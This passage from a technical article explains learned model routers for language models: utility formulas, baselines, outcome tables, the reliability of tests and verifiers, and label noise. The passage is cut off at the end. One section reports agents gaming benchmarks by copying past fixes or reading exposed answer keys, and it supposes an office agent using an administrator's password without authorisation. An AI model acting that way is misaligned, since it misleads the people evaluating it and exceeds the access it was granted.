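# Learned model routers: training on verified task outcomes and the risk of optimising a proxy for quality

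## What a model router does and how it is compared with simpler choices

A model router is a program that picks which AI model will handle a request. It picks from a fixed set called the model pool, which consists mostly of large language models, which write text or code in reply to a prompt. The router's routing policy is the rule it uses to choose a model based on what it knows about the request. The policy can be very simple, such as sending any request that contains program code to the coding model, or it can be a neural network fitted to hundreds of thousands of past results.

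Routing can save money because, on everyday requests, models differ far more in price than in the quality of their answers. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) uses a hypothetical price list, in the range of September 2026 rates, on which a token (the word fragment by which providers bill) costs 25 times as much from the top model as from the cheapest. A simple task such as reformatting a column of dates does not need the top model. Models also have different strengths. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 small models of about the same size and found that different ones led in mathematics, code and logic. A router can therefore aim to lower the bill, improve the results, or trade one against the other. *LLMRouterBench* gives OpenAI's GPT-5 and Hugging Face's HuggingChat-Omni as examples of products with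 a built-in router. The router described in *HyDRA* (2026) serves every user of GitHub Copilot's chat in the VS Code editor, according to its developers.

### Cascades, ensembles and mixtures of experts

A router in the strict sense chooses a model once, before any model starts answering. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) contrasts this with a cascade, which tries a cheap model first and escalates to a stronger one if a check finds the first answer inadequate. A cascade has more information to use because the check can inspect an actual answer, but every escalated request incurs the cost of both calls and makes the user wait for two answers in turn. If the strong model costs 25 times as much as the cheap one, an escalated request costs 26 units, compared with 25 for the strong model alone.

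The quality of the check matters more than the extra unit. *RouterBench* (Hu, Bieker and colleagues, 2024) simulated cascades in which the check gave the correct verdict except at a chosen error rate. The cascades clearly beat every individual model at error rates up to 0.1, but their performance could fall rapidly above 0.2. Some later systems combine routing with cascading and choose which model to try next after each answer.

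An ensemble sends the same request to several models and combines their answers. In LLM-Blender, a 2023 system that Moslem and Kelleher describe, one component ranks the answers by comparing them in pairs, and a second fuses the best ones into a single text. An ensemble improves quality but does not save money, because its cost grows with the number of models.

"Routing" can also refer to a process inside a single model. A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks and sends each token through a few of them. Elbakoury and colleagues distinguish this from the routing described here because it happens within one pass through one network, is trained jointly with the rest of that network, and is hidden from the application calling the model. They also distinguish routing from load balancing, which spreads traffic over interchangeable copies of one model to keep a service fast and available.

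### Predictor and selector

Most routers have two parts. In the notation of Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, every pairing of a request with a model has a correctness label, 1 or 0, and a cost. The predictor estimates, for each model in the pool, the probability that the label will be 1. The selector turns these estimates into a choice. If cost does not matter, it takes the model with the highest estimate. If cost does matter, it takes the model with the highest utility:

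U = (1 − λ) × predicted success − λ × normalised cost

Normalised cost is the price of the call, rescaled so it can be compared with a probability, for instance as a fraction of the most expensive model's price. The cost weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much probability of success the router trades for each unit of cost saved. At λ = 0 only success counts, and at λ = 1 only cost does.

For example, a router might choose between two models, a cheap one with a normalised cost of 0.1 and an expensive one with a cost of 1. On an easy request, the predictor gives the cheap model a 0.95 chance of success and the expensive one 0.97. On a hard request, it gives them 0.30 and 0.80.

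| λ | Easy request: U cheap / U dear | Choice | Hard request: U cheap / U dear | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 / 0.97 | dear | 0.30 / 0.80 | dear |
| 0.2 | 0.74 / 0.58 | cheap | 0.22 / 0.44 | dear |
| 0.5 | 0.43 / −0.02 | cheap | 0.10 / −0.10 | cheap |

With two models, the formula selects the expensive one when its advantage in predicted success is greater than λ/(1 − λ) times its extra cost. At λ = 0.2 that threshold is 0.225, so the hard request, with an advantage of 0.50, goes to the expensive model, and the easy request, with 0.02, goes to the cheap one. The easy request switches to the cheap model at a λ of about 0.02 and the hard one at about 0.36. A router is useful only between those two values, because below them every request goes to the expensive model and above them every request goes to the cheap one.

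The notation varies between papers. Hu and colleagues score each model as λ × predicted performance − cost, so their λ is a willingness to pay, and a higher value means more spending. An operator can also fix a budget and maximise quality within it, or set a minimum quality and minimise cost. *HyDRA* takes the last approach. Its predictor estimates how much reasoning, code generation, debugging and tool use a request needs, and its selector chooses the cheapest model that meets those requirements. In every version, the selector treats the predictor's estimates as accurate, so the router optimises for whatever the predictor learned to predict.

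### The outcome table and its labels

A predictor learns from an outcome table, which records whether each model in the pool succeeded on each task and how much the attempt cost. Hu and colleagues published a table with 405,467 entries covering 11 models. With a full table, anyone can test a routing policy without calling the models again, by looking up the entry for the model the policy would have chosen for each task. Filling the table is expensive. Li and colleagues spent $2,771.84 on fees and used about 1,000 hours of processor time for 391,645 entries.

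Prices supply the cost column. The quality column needs a label for every answer, and there are four usual sources:

- **Human preference.** People see two answers to a prompt and vote for the better one. Chatbot Arena, a website where users question two anonymous models at once, has collected such votes in bulk.
- **A judge.** A language model grades the answers, or picks the better of two. This is cheap: Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024), in *RouteLLM*, obtained some 120,000 comparisons for about $700.
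- **A learned reward model.** This is a model that others have trained to give an answer a numerical score. Zooter, a router from 2023, learned from scores of this kind, and Ong and colleagues object that any bias in the reward model can pass into the routing.
- **A verifier.** A procedure checks the result against something outside the model's own account, such as a test suite or an answer key.

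Votes usually rank one answer above another, and the higher-ranked answer may still be wrong. A verifier records success or failure for each answer separately, which is the form the utility formula requires. How much we can conclude from that record depends on the check the verifier uses.

### The best single model, the random mix and the oracle

A claim that a router saves money or improves results needs a baseline. Suppose an outcome table covers 100 tasks and two models. The cheap model costs $0.10 per task and solves 70, while the expensive model costs $1.00 per task and solves 85. Both models solve 60 of the tasks, only the cheap model solves another 10, only the expensive model solves another 25, and neither solves the remaining 5.

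| Policy | Tasks solved | Cost of 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap model only | 70 | $10.00 |
| Dear model only (best single model) | 85 | $100.00 |
| Coin flip between them | 77.5 on average | $55.00 |
| Oracle | 95 | $32.50 |

The best-single-model policy sends every request to the model with the highest average success, which here is the expensive one. A customer without a router would do the same. Li and colleagues choose the model from the test results themselves, which makes the policy slightly harder to beat than if the model were chosen in advance.

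The oracle is an imaginary router that has every model's result before it chooses. It picks the cheapest model that succeeds, and on the five tasks that no model solves, it spends only the cheap model's fee. No real router has this information, so the oracle is an upper bound. The oracle gap is the difference in success rate between the oracle and a given policy. In this example, the gap for the best single model is 10 points.

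The random mix sends each request to one of two models at random, regardless of its content. It is the baseline most often needed to judge claims of savings. If a share t of the requests goes to the more expensive model, the expected cost is 10 + 90t dollars and the expected number of solved tasks is 70 + 15t. Both increase linearly with t, so on a plot of success against cost, the mixes form the straight line between the two models. A random-number generator is enough to reach any point on that line.

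A router that costs $55 and solves 77 or 78 of the 100 tasks does no better than the coin flip, even though it could truthfully be advertised as keeping 91% of the expensive model's quality and cutting the bill by 45%. A router that solves 80 tasks for $40 does better, because a random mix would solve only 75 at that price. A random mix would need $70 to solve 80 tasks, so the router's skill saves $30. The other $30 of the apparent saving against the expensive model comes from accepting five more failures, which doesn't require a router.

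Elbakoury and colleagues describe a case in which a router can do no better than splitting traffic at random between two models. The cheap model is right on 90% of requests and the expensive one on 99%, and the router cannot tell from the requests which ones the cheap model will get wrong. It therefore predicts a 0.90 chance of success for the cheap model on every request, which is accurate on average. To reach 98% accuracy, it must still send 88.9% of the traffic to the expensive model. If that model is 25 times the price of the cheap one, the bill is only about a tenth lower than if it handled every request.

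With more than two models, the line becomes the upper edge of the shape enclosing them all on the plot, because a router can choose at random between any two neighbouring models on that edge. Hu and colleagues call the policy that follows this edge the Zero router, and count a router as significant only if it does better. Their own two trained predictors did not clearly beat it in all cases. Li and colleagues test against a weaker baseline, a random router that draws evenly from the whole pool, including poor models. Beating this baseline shows little, since always using any one above-average model would beat it too.

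### The first routers and what they learned from

Three early systems are still standard comparisons, and Li and colleagues test all three. The systems differ most in their training labels.

In *FrugalGPT*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) built a cascade. They trained DistilBERT, a small text model, on questions with known answers to estimate whether an answer to a question was correct. An optimiser then chose which models to call, in what order, and how high a score each answer needed, all within a budget. When the task was to tell from financial headlines which way the gold price was moving, the cascade called GPT-J first and accepted its answer if the score was above 0.96. Otherwise it called J1-L, with a threshold of 0.37, and only then GPT-4. This cost 80% less than GPT-4 alone and was 1.5% more accurate, which is possible because GPT-4 was wrong on about 6% of the headlines where GPT-J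 was right. The largest saving they report at equal accuracy is 98%, at March 2023 prices. They use the term "LLM router", but as Moslem and Kelleher point out, the list of models is the same for every request.

In *Hybrid LLM*, Ding, Mallick and colleagues (2024) built a router that chooses between a small model and a large one before either has answered. They scored both models' answers with BARTScore, an automatic measure of how close a text comes to a reference answer, and labelled a request "easy" when the small model's score was at least as high as the large one's. They then trained a text encoder to predict that label from the request alone. A question that both models answer equally badly therefore counts as easy, and sending it to the small model does save money. When the small model was much weaker than the large one, they relaxed the label to let its score fall short by a set margin.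 They report up to 40% fewer calls to the large model with no drop in quality, though they measured quality with the same BARTScore they had used for the labels.

*Optimal Model Activation Policies for Inference Networks of Large Language Models* (2026) rebuilds the training sets for *FrugalGPT* and *Hybrid LLM*, which use different labels. For *FrugalGPT*, the label is 1 if the small model's answer matches the true answer. For *Hybrid LLM*, the label is 1 if the small model's answer is closer to the true answer than the other model's, even if it is wrong.

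Ong and colleagues used human votes to train their routers, taking about 65,000 of 80,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons between 64 models. On average, any given pair of models appeared in fewer than 0.1% of these comparisons, so the researchers sorted the models into ten tiers, treated the top two as "strong" and the third as "weak", and trained routers to predict the probability that a strong model would beat a weak one. A router sends the request to the strong model if that probability reaches a threshold α. They score each router by the share of the quality gap between the weak and strong models that it recovers, averaged over all levels of spending. A random router scores 0.5 on this measure, which serves as the baseline.

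When Ong and colleagues trained their four routers on the votes alone, the routers did no better than chance, scoring between 0.47 and 0.52 on MMLU, a multiple-choice examination in 57 subjects, and between 0.44 and 0.48 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When they added about 1,500 MMLU questions with an answer key, less than 2% of the training data, the MMLU scores rose to between 0.57 and 0.60. They attribute the gain to the similarity between the training and test questions. The added questions did come from another part of the same examination, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of checked answers from the benefit of familiar questions. Labels from a GPT-4 judge also helped, especially on MT Bench, a set of open-ended questions that was also graded by a judge. The best router scored 0.80 on it.

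## What a verified outcome establishes, and what it leaves out

A verified outcome records whether one output, from one run of one model, passed one check. The outcome table keeps only a 1 or a 0, and a router treats every 1 alike. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separates two claims that a 1 might support. A patch, or proposed code change, is plausible if it passes a specified set of tests, and correct if the program then behaves as intended in every situation it has to handle. A finite set of tests covers only some of those situations, so passing them is evidence of correctness but not proof. The strength of that evidence depends on which behaviours the tests cover, whether their expected results are right, and whether the tests ran properly.

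### Verifiers and the alternatives to them

The first four rows of this table are verifiers. The last three are the labels developers use when they have no verifier or cannot afford one.

| Source of the label | What it checks | Who could dispute it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-match answer | Whether the final answer equals the one in the key | An expert who finds an error in the key, or anyone who words a correct answer differently |
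| Unit tests | Whether the code gives the expected results on chosen inputs | A developer who knows of an input the tests omit, or whose valid fix fails them |
| Execution check | Whether the system ends in the required state, for instance with an invoice in the right account | The system's owner, who may object to how the agent got there |
| Formal proof | Whether every step follows by the rules of a logic | A mathematician or engineer who thinks the formal statement does not express the intended claim |
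| Preference vote | Which of two answers a person liked better | Another voter, or an expert who spots an error in the winning answer |
| Judge grade | Whether a language model considers the answer good | Anyone who reads the answer differently, including a second judge |
| Reward-model score | How closely an answer resembles those that earlier raters liked | Users whose standards differ from those of the raters |

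A formal proof leaves the least room for dispute because a program checks each step. It is also the hardest to obtain for everyday work, since someone must first write the requirement in a formal language.

Exact matching works well for arithmetic but badly for prose. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a contract-review system that had to extract the offending passage from a clause. An extract passed if the words it shared with a human reviewer's extract made up at least half of all the words in the two combined. Some extracts that a human reader accepted failed this check because they left out boilerplate or used an ellipsis.

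Unit tests for software repair usually come in two sets. One set fails before the bug is fixed and passes afterwards. The other set, the regression tests, passes both before and after, which shows that the fix has not broken anything they cover. The program that runs the tests can also be faulty. Wu and colleagues recount an early audit of automatic repair tools in which the PHP test set-up let the patched PHP interpreter help determine whether its own tests passed.

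A judge and an answer key can produce different scores for the same answers. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) reports a difference of 13 points between the two on MMLU and 10.3 points on MedQA, a set of medical examination questions. The judge gave credit for the quality of the explanation, while scoring with the key counted only the final answer. The paper recommends taking a router's training labels from whichever measure is closer to what its users need.

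Even a judge that can run code is a weak substitute for a verifier. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches for Django, a Python web framework, at three levels of effort. The models could read the code and write their own tests. Of the 55 patches the study classed as wrong, the reviewer accepted 45% at the best of the nine settings and 78% at the worst. Reviewers rejected correct patches much less often, in 27 of 315 reviews (about 9%) across all settings.

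### Passes that do not show ability

A model can pick the right letter in a multiple-choice test by guessing or by faulty reasoning. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions with four options each and guesses the other 40. It will get about 10 of those right and score about 70, so roughly one in seven of its passes is luck. That may not matter to a user who needs only the letter, but a router uses the score to predict success on new requests, and a lucky guess is no evidence of that. Guessing also raises the scores of weak models more, because they guess more often. A model that knows only 20 of the answers will score about 40, so a 40-point gap in knowledge shrinks to 30 points in the outcome table, and a cheaper, weaker model looks like better value than it is.

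A model can also finish a task in a way that its user would forbid. Tests and execution checks examine the final state, which many different actions can produce. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro, a software-repair benchmark, after finding that some models had copied fixes from the projects' records of past changes. Wahi found agents reading answer keys that a cache had left accessible. They passed 100% of their tests, although their true capability was 68%. An office agent might similarly file an expense claim by using an administrator's password without authorisation. The claim would be in the system, so the execution check would record a success. More checks on the final state would not catch this, so the operator has to block the forbidden route or inspect the log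 of what the agent did.

### How often tests reject correct fixes

OpenAI has audited the tests of two widely used software-repair benchmarks. One of them, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 issues, mostly bug reports, from 12 open-source Python projects, along with the tests developers wrote for the original fixes. Its creators had already tried to remove unfair problems in 2024, when three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidates.

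OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently over 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests enforced details of one particular implementation. In 18.8%, they checked for functions that the description did not mention, and another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

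The 59.4% is therefore a share of the hard problems that OpenAI audited. If the other 362 were all sound, the share for the whole benchmark would be 82 in 500, or 16.4%. The real figure could be higher, since the engineers did not review those 362, but it is unlikely to be near 59.4%. The o3 model regularly passed the tests on those problems, which would be difficult if the tests rejected most correct fixes. OpenAI's sample also probably left out most of the problems whose tests accept wrong fixes, because such tests are easy to pass.

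Two of OpenAI's examples show how a correct fix can fail. One issue is a request for a diagram-drawing tool to read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the issue, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In the other example, the original developers fixed three issues in a mathematical function together. The task description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three.

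A model that remembers the published fix can still pass such tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the task description did not clearly specify. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from Django's later release notes. An outcome table would record this as skill at repairing software, although remembering a published fix does not help with a new bug in a private codebase.

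OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing all 731 public tasks. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published by OpenAI in July 2026, reports the results. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents examined each of these and a researcher made the final decision, which gave 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. Unlike the 59.4%, these are shares of the whole public set, but they leave out any broken tasks among the 445 that the filter did not flag.

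By then, models had reached a pass rate of 80.3% on those 731 tasks. If 27.4% of the tasks were broken, only 72.6% were sound, so at least 7.7 points of the pass rate must have come from broken tasks. Using the engineers' count of broken tasks, the figure is at least 14.4 points. Some of these passes may reflect good work by a model that guessed an unstated requirement. Others may be incomplete fixes, because some tests checked too little of the requested feature. Such tests were the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent review.

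### How often tests accept wrong fixes

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) adds stricter tests to SWE-bench Verified to look for wrong fixes that pass the existing ones. A language model first wrote tests for parts of the affected code that the existing tests did not reach. It then wrote deliberately wrong patches that still passed, and added tests to catch them. In one Django task, a password must be converted to text before the program passes it on. The original tests tried only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

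Yu and colleagues applied the new tests to 11,041 passing patches from 30 leading agents and rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and the agent dropped to fifth place. UTBoost, an earlier attempt to strengthen the same benchmark, had lowered that agent's score by only one point, so the measured rate of false passes depends on how thoroughly the patches are tested.

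Stricter tests can also reject more correct work. Shen and colleagues used these new tests to label their 90 Django patches, 60 as wrong and 30 as correct, then rechecked every label and changed 11. Eight patches labelled wrong were correct, in seven cases because the failing test checked a detail such as a helper function's name or the text of a message. Three patches labelled correct were wrong. This left 55 wrong patches, and for 32 of them the issue may not require the behaviour that the failing test checks. The share of passing patches that are wrong depends a good deal on whether "wrong" means differing from the official fix or failing to do what the issue requires.

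### Maintainers' reviews of passing patches

A project's maintainers judge a patch on more than whether it passes the tests. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, paid four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written patches and 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged into their main code. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model whose patches they accepted on 34% of tasks would score 50%.

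After this adjustment, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would still not have been merged. On average, the tests' pass rate was 24.2 points higher than the maintainers'. Some patches failed to fix the bug or broke other code, and others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. A user who wants a quick repair might accept the badly written ones, but a company that must maintain the code for ten years might not.

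GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models, so a router trained only on test results would overrate it for a team that cares about quality. The newest models in the study date from 2025, and none could revise its work after feedback, as a human contributor would. METR therefore does not claim that models cannot meet the maintainers' standard.

METR also had maintainers review 31 patches that the tests had rejected, and they found a valid patch for only one of 27 issues. This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's finding of 82 flawed problems, because OpenAI counted problems whose tests could reject a correct fix, and a patch that fails such a test may still be wrong. METR counted only the valid patches that the tests had actually rejected.

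In an earlier and smaller study, METR (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of issues (±19 points). METR's own staff then reviewed the patches for missing tests, poor documentation, formatting errors and code that would be hard to maintain. Some benchmarks now check for such problems directly. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes one that combines hidden tests with criteria written by maintainers, covering behaviour, regressions, style and project conventions.

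A maintainer's approval is fallible too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 AI-written changes that maintainers had merged and that were meant to make software faster. Measurements confirmed the improvement in 18. Another nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Of the 28 changes that came with tests, 17 had tests that also passed on the old, slow code, so those tests could not have shown that the change worked.

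### Noise in outcome labels

Even a perfect verifier produces noisy labels, because a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Models usually choose their words partly at random, and an early difference can lead an agent to a different solution. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. When they ran the same agent ten times over all 500 tasks, its best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent and its settings. Turning off random word choice did not remove the variation, because rounding and parallel processing also affect a model's output.

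Results vary much more on individual tasks. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time, so 37.4% had mixed results. *AgentLens* (2026) reports mixed results on 16 of 32 test points for an agent that its developers ran five times. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense-claim task in one run and 0.10 in another.

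A single run can hide a large difference in reliability. *Switchcraft* (2026), which describes a router for requests involving software tools, compares a model that is right 95% of the time with one that is right 55% of the time. If each gets one attempt, both will succeed and be labelled 1 in about 52% of cases. In a preliminary experiment, the developers instead ran each model 20 times on every request and used the fraction of successes as the label.

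Three runs are cheaper. Becker and Garg (2026), in *Training an Agentic Router for Optimal Cost-Performance on SWE Tasks*, used that number for their software-repair router. If a model's true chance of success on a task is p, the chance of seeing k successes in three independent runs is

C(3, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)³⁻ᵏ

where C(3, k) is the number of ways to place k successes among three runs. For a model that succeeds half the time, the chances of 0, 1, 2 and 3 successes are 12.5%, 37.5%, 37.5% and 12.5%. One time in four, then, it will look as if it always fails or always succeeds. The standard error of the measured rate is √(p(1 − p)/3), or 29 percentage points at p = 0.5. With 20 runs it would be 11 points. Working backwards from the result gives the range of true success rates that are compatible with it, using exact 95% confidence intervals:

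| Successes in three runs | Measured rate | Compatible true rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 71% |
| 1 | 33% | 1% to 91% |
| 2 | 67% | 9% to 99% |
| 3 | 100% | 29% to 100% |

Noise in one-run labels matters less if the predictor estimates each model's chance of success from many similar tasks, because the labels are right on average and their errors tend to cancel out. With 300 similar tasks and one run on each, the standard error of a model's average success rate is at most 2.9 percentage points.

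Labels that name only the winning model are more fragile. Suppose an expensive model succeeds 80% of the time on one kind of task and a cheap one 70%, and each gets three runs per task. The expensive model will have more successes on 42.2% of tasks, the cheap one on 21.5%, and they will tie on the other 36.3%. Becker and Garg gave ties to the cheaper model. Under that rule, the cheap model would win on about 58% of these tasks, even though it is less likely to succeed, and collecting more tasks of the same kind would not correct the error. In their data, GPT-5.5 was the sole winner on 22 of 497 tasks, and on 18 of those it won by a single run.

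Lai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Sampled Outcomes to Capability Distributions*, measured how often the winning model changes between runs. They took questions with known answers, reworded each one five ways, and ran six models five times on every version. The winning model depended on the run for 97% of questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and for about 65% in a mathematics set and a reading set. These figures overstate the damage, because a switch between two nearly equal models does little harm. But when Lai and colleagues trained 100 routers, each on a different random choice of runs, the routers' test results also varied noticeably. They propose scoring each model by its average over repeated runs, with a deduction for inconsistency, and report that this generally improved the trade-off between quality and cost.

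### Work that has no cheap verifier

Developers can easily fill an outcome table only for tasks with checkable answers, such as examination questions, mathematics with numerical answers and code with tests. These are a narrow selection of what people ask models to do, even within programming. An issue could enter SWE-bench Verified only if a developer had already fixed it and written tests for the fix, and experts then discarded more than two-thirds of the candidates they reviewed. The human fixes in METR's 2026 sample changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in its earlier study.

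Requests for a eulogy, a marketing plan or advice on a dispute with a landlord have no answer key, so a router trained on verified outcomes must extrapolate to route them. One pattern Becker and Garg gave their router was to choose Claude Opus 4.7 when an issue describes inconsistent behaviour and the function it names appears in more than two source files. Nothing in a request for a eulogy corresponds to that. The models may also rank differently on such requests, since a cheap model that matches an expensive one at school mathematics could still write worse letters.

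A small drop in success on unverified requests can cancel a larger gain on the rest. Suppose 20% of requests resemble the training tasks, and the router raises success on them by 5 points, which adds 1 point to the overall success rate. If the router lowers success on the other 80% by 1.25 points, the overall gain disappears, and the operator's tests will not show the loss.

Developers can extend the outcome table to such work if they accept a weaker label. Wahi wanted to rate code quality, for which no test exists, in 54 directories. Senior engineers scored 15 of them, and a language model that Wahi had tuned to match their scores labelled the other 39. Wahi concedes that this treats a model's labels as ground truth, which the paper argues against, but explains that the alternative was to have no benchmark.

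A direct test of transfer would involve training a router on verified tasks and having people assess its choices on open-ended ones. Becker and Garg trained and tested their router on SWE-bench Verified, so their results apply to new issues of the same kind. Ong and colleagues' chance-level results concern transfer in the opposite direction, since their routers were trained on votes from open-ended conversations and tested on questions with an answer key. METR's reviews covered a much smaller step, checking whether patches that passed the tests would also satisfy a maintainer, and about half did not.

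## How a router learns from outcomes

How a router learns depends on which outcomes its developer can see. On a benchmark, the developer can run every model on every task and record all the outcomes. In a live service, each request normally goes to one model, so the developer doesn't learn how the others would have done. If a router makes several calls on one task, the verifier checks only the final result, which doesn't show which call was responsible for it. Nearly all the published results for these methods come from their developers, who also set up the routers used for comparison.

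### Complete outcome tables

The simplest method is nearest-neighbour routing. It uses a text encoder, a small model that turns a text into a list of numbers (an embedding) so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each new request, the router finds the k tasks in the outcome table with the most similar embeddings and uses each model's success rate on those tasks as its predicted chance of success. Only the encoder needs training, and developers usually use one that is already trained.

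In this example, k is 5 and the pool has a small, a medium and a large model, with normalised costs of 0.1, 0.2 and 1:

| Similar past task | Small | Medium | Large | Cheapest model that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | small |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | small |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | medium |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | small |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | medium |
| **Predicted success** | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | |
| **Utility at λ = 0.1** | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.80 | |
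| **Utility at λ = 0.5** | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.00 | |

The router chooses the large model at λ = 0.1 and the medium one at λ = 0.5. Five tasks are too few to estimate a success rate reliably, but a larger k includes tasks less similar to the request. Some routers therefore use more neighbours and give the closest ones more weight.

A success classifier replaces the lookup with a fitted function. For each model in the pool, the developer trains a function that takes the request's embedding and returns a probability of success, p. Training adjusts the function to reduce the log loss, which for one task with outcome y (1 or 0) is

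−y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

When the model fails a task, a prediction of 0.99 gives a loss of 4.6, while a prediction of 0.6 gives a loss of 0.9, so the loss penalises overconfidence. If the classifier has to give the same prediction p for a group of requests, and the model succeeds on a share s of them, the average loss is lowest at p = s. The classifier's output can therefore go straight into the utility formula, provided that new requests resemble the training tasks. Hu and colleagues trained two predictors for RouterBench, a nearest-neighbour router and a small neural network.

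### Why one "best model" label loses information

Some developers instead label each task with the one model that should have handled it, and train a classifier to predict that label. The label is usually the cheapest model that succeeded, as in the last column of the table. There, the small model is the label for three tasks, the medium model for two and the large model for none, even though only the large model succeeded on all five. A classifier trained on these labels would pick the small model, which has the lowest predicted success of the three.

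The labels are the choices the oracle made after seeing every result. A real router that copies the oracle's most frequent choice here will fail on about 40% of similar requests.

When each training task is labelled with one model that solved it, breaking ties at random can teach the router to pick a weaker model. Suppose two strong models solve the same 60 of 100 similar tasks, and a weak model solves only the other 40. Each strong model gets about 30 labels and the weak model gets 40, so the router picks the weak model. A router that predicts each model's chance of success separately would estimate 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, and pick a strong model.

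Separate predictions are also easier to maintain. When prices change or an operator wants a different cost weight, the selector can recalculate the utilities from the same predictions. Labels that name the cheapest successful model depend on the prices at the time of labelling. Adding a model to the pool means training one more classifier, whereas with single labels the developer must relabel every task on which the new model might be the best choice.

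### Predicting success by reasoning

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Models Under SCOPE*, built SCOPE, a router that can take on a new model without retraining once that model has answered 250 questions chosen to represent the range of tasks. They recorded whether each model answered each question correctly and how many tokens it used. For a new question, SCOPE looks up the most similar of the 250 and passes a candidate model's results on them, written out as text, to a language model trained as a predictor. The predictor writes brief reasoning, then forecasts whether the candidate will answer correctly and how many tokens it will need.

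The predictor first learned to imitate a teacher model's explanations of outcomes, which the teacher wrote after seeing each question and its actual outcome. The predictor then underwent reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A forecast scored a point for the right verdict and could score more for a token estimate close to the true count, but a badly formatted forecast scored nothing. Because the verdict is only yes or no, it cannot distinguish a 55% chance of success from a 95% chance. SCOPE compensates by averaging the utility based on the forecast with one based on the model's actual results on the similar questions.

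Cao and colleagues tested SCOPE on held-out questions from the same examinations as its training data, using seven models it had been trained on. They then tested it on 250 harder questions, using four models it had not been trained on. The table shows SCOPE's results when it ignored cost.

| Policy | Familiar examinations: accuracy | Cost | Harder questions: accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
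| SCOPE | 75.0% | $0.63 | 50.8% | $3.08 |
| GraphRouter | 73.0% | $0.72 | 42.0% | $1.37 |
| Most expensive model | 65.1% | $2.50 | 41.2% | $11.89 |
| Random choice | 57.1% | $0.65 | 41.6% | $3.59 |
| Cheapest model | 52.4% | $0.02 | 38.4% | $0.46 |
| Nearest neighbour | 35.7% | $0.16 | 40.4% | $11.79 |

GraphRouter is an earlier system that learns from a graph linking tasks, questions and models. SCOPE's lead over it on the familiar examinations is small. The percentages are consistent with a test of about 250 questions, where two percentage points would be five questions. On the harder questions, SCOPE leads by 22 questions out of 250.

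The abstract of *Models Under SCOPE* reports an accuracy gain of up to 25.7%, which appears to be relative. The gain is over Claude Sonnet 4.5, which cost $11.86 on the harder questions. One baseline router cost exactly the same and scored 40.4%, so it probably sent every question to Claude. A rise from 40.4% to 50.8% is a relative gain of 25.7%, or 10.4 percentage points.

On the familiar examinations, the nearest-neighbour baseline and two other trained baselines scored well below the cheapest model used alone. Cao and colleagues describe these baselines as classifiers with the models as labels, so the problems with single labels may explain the low scores. Poor tuning could also explain them. Either way, the scores provide little evidence about nearest-neighbour routing that averages each model's success rate.

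### When only the chosen model's result is known

Mathematicians call a problem with this kind of partial feedback a contextual bandit. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine, because a gambler choosing among several machines sees the payout only from the one he plays. In round t, the router receives a request x_t (the context), chooses a model a_t and observes a reward r(x_t, a_t) only for that model. The goal is to maximise the expected total reward over all rounds. The choice of model does not affect which request comes next, so each round can be judged separately.

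The main difficulty is that past choices determine what the record contains. Take the easy and hard requests from the earlier example, where the cheap model has a 95% chance of success on an easy request and 30% on a hard one, and the expensive model has 97% and 80%. Suppose an operator has been sending 90% of easy requests to the cheap model and 90% of hard ones to the expensive model, and has handled 1,000 of each:

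| | Cheap model | Expensive model |
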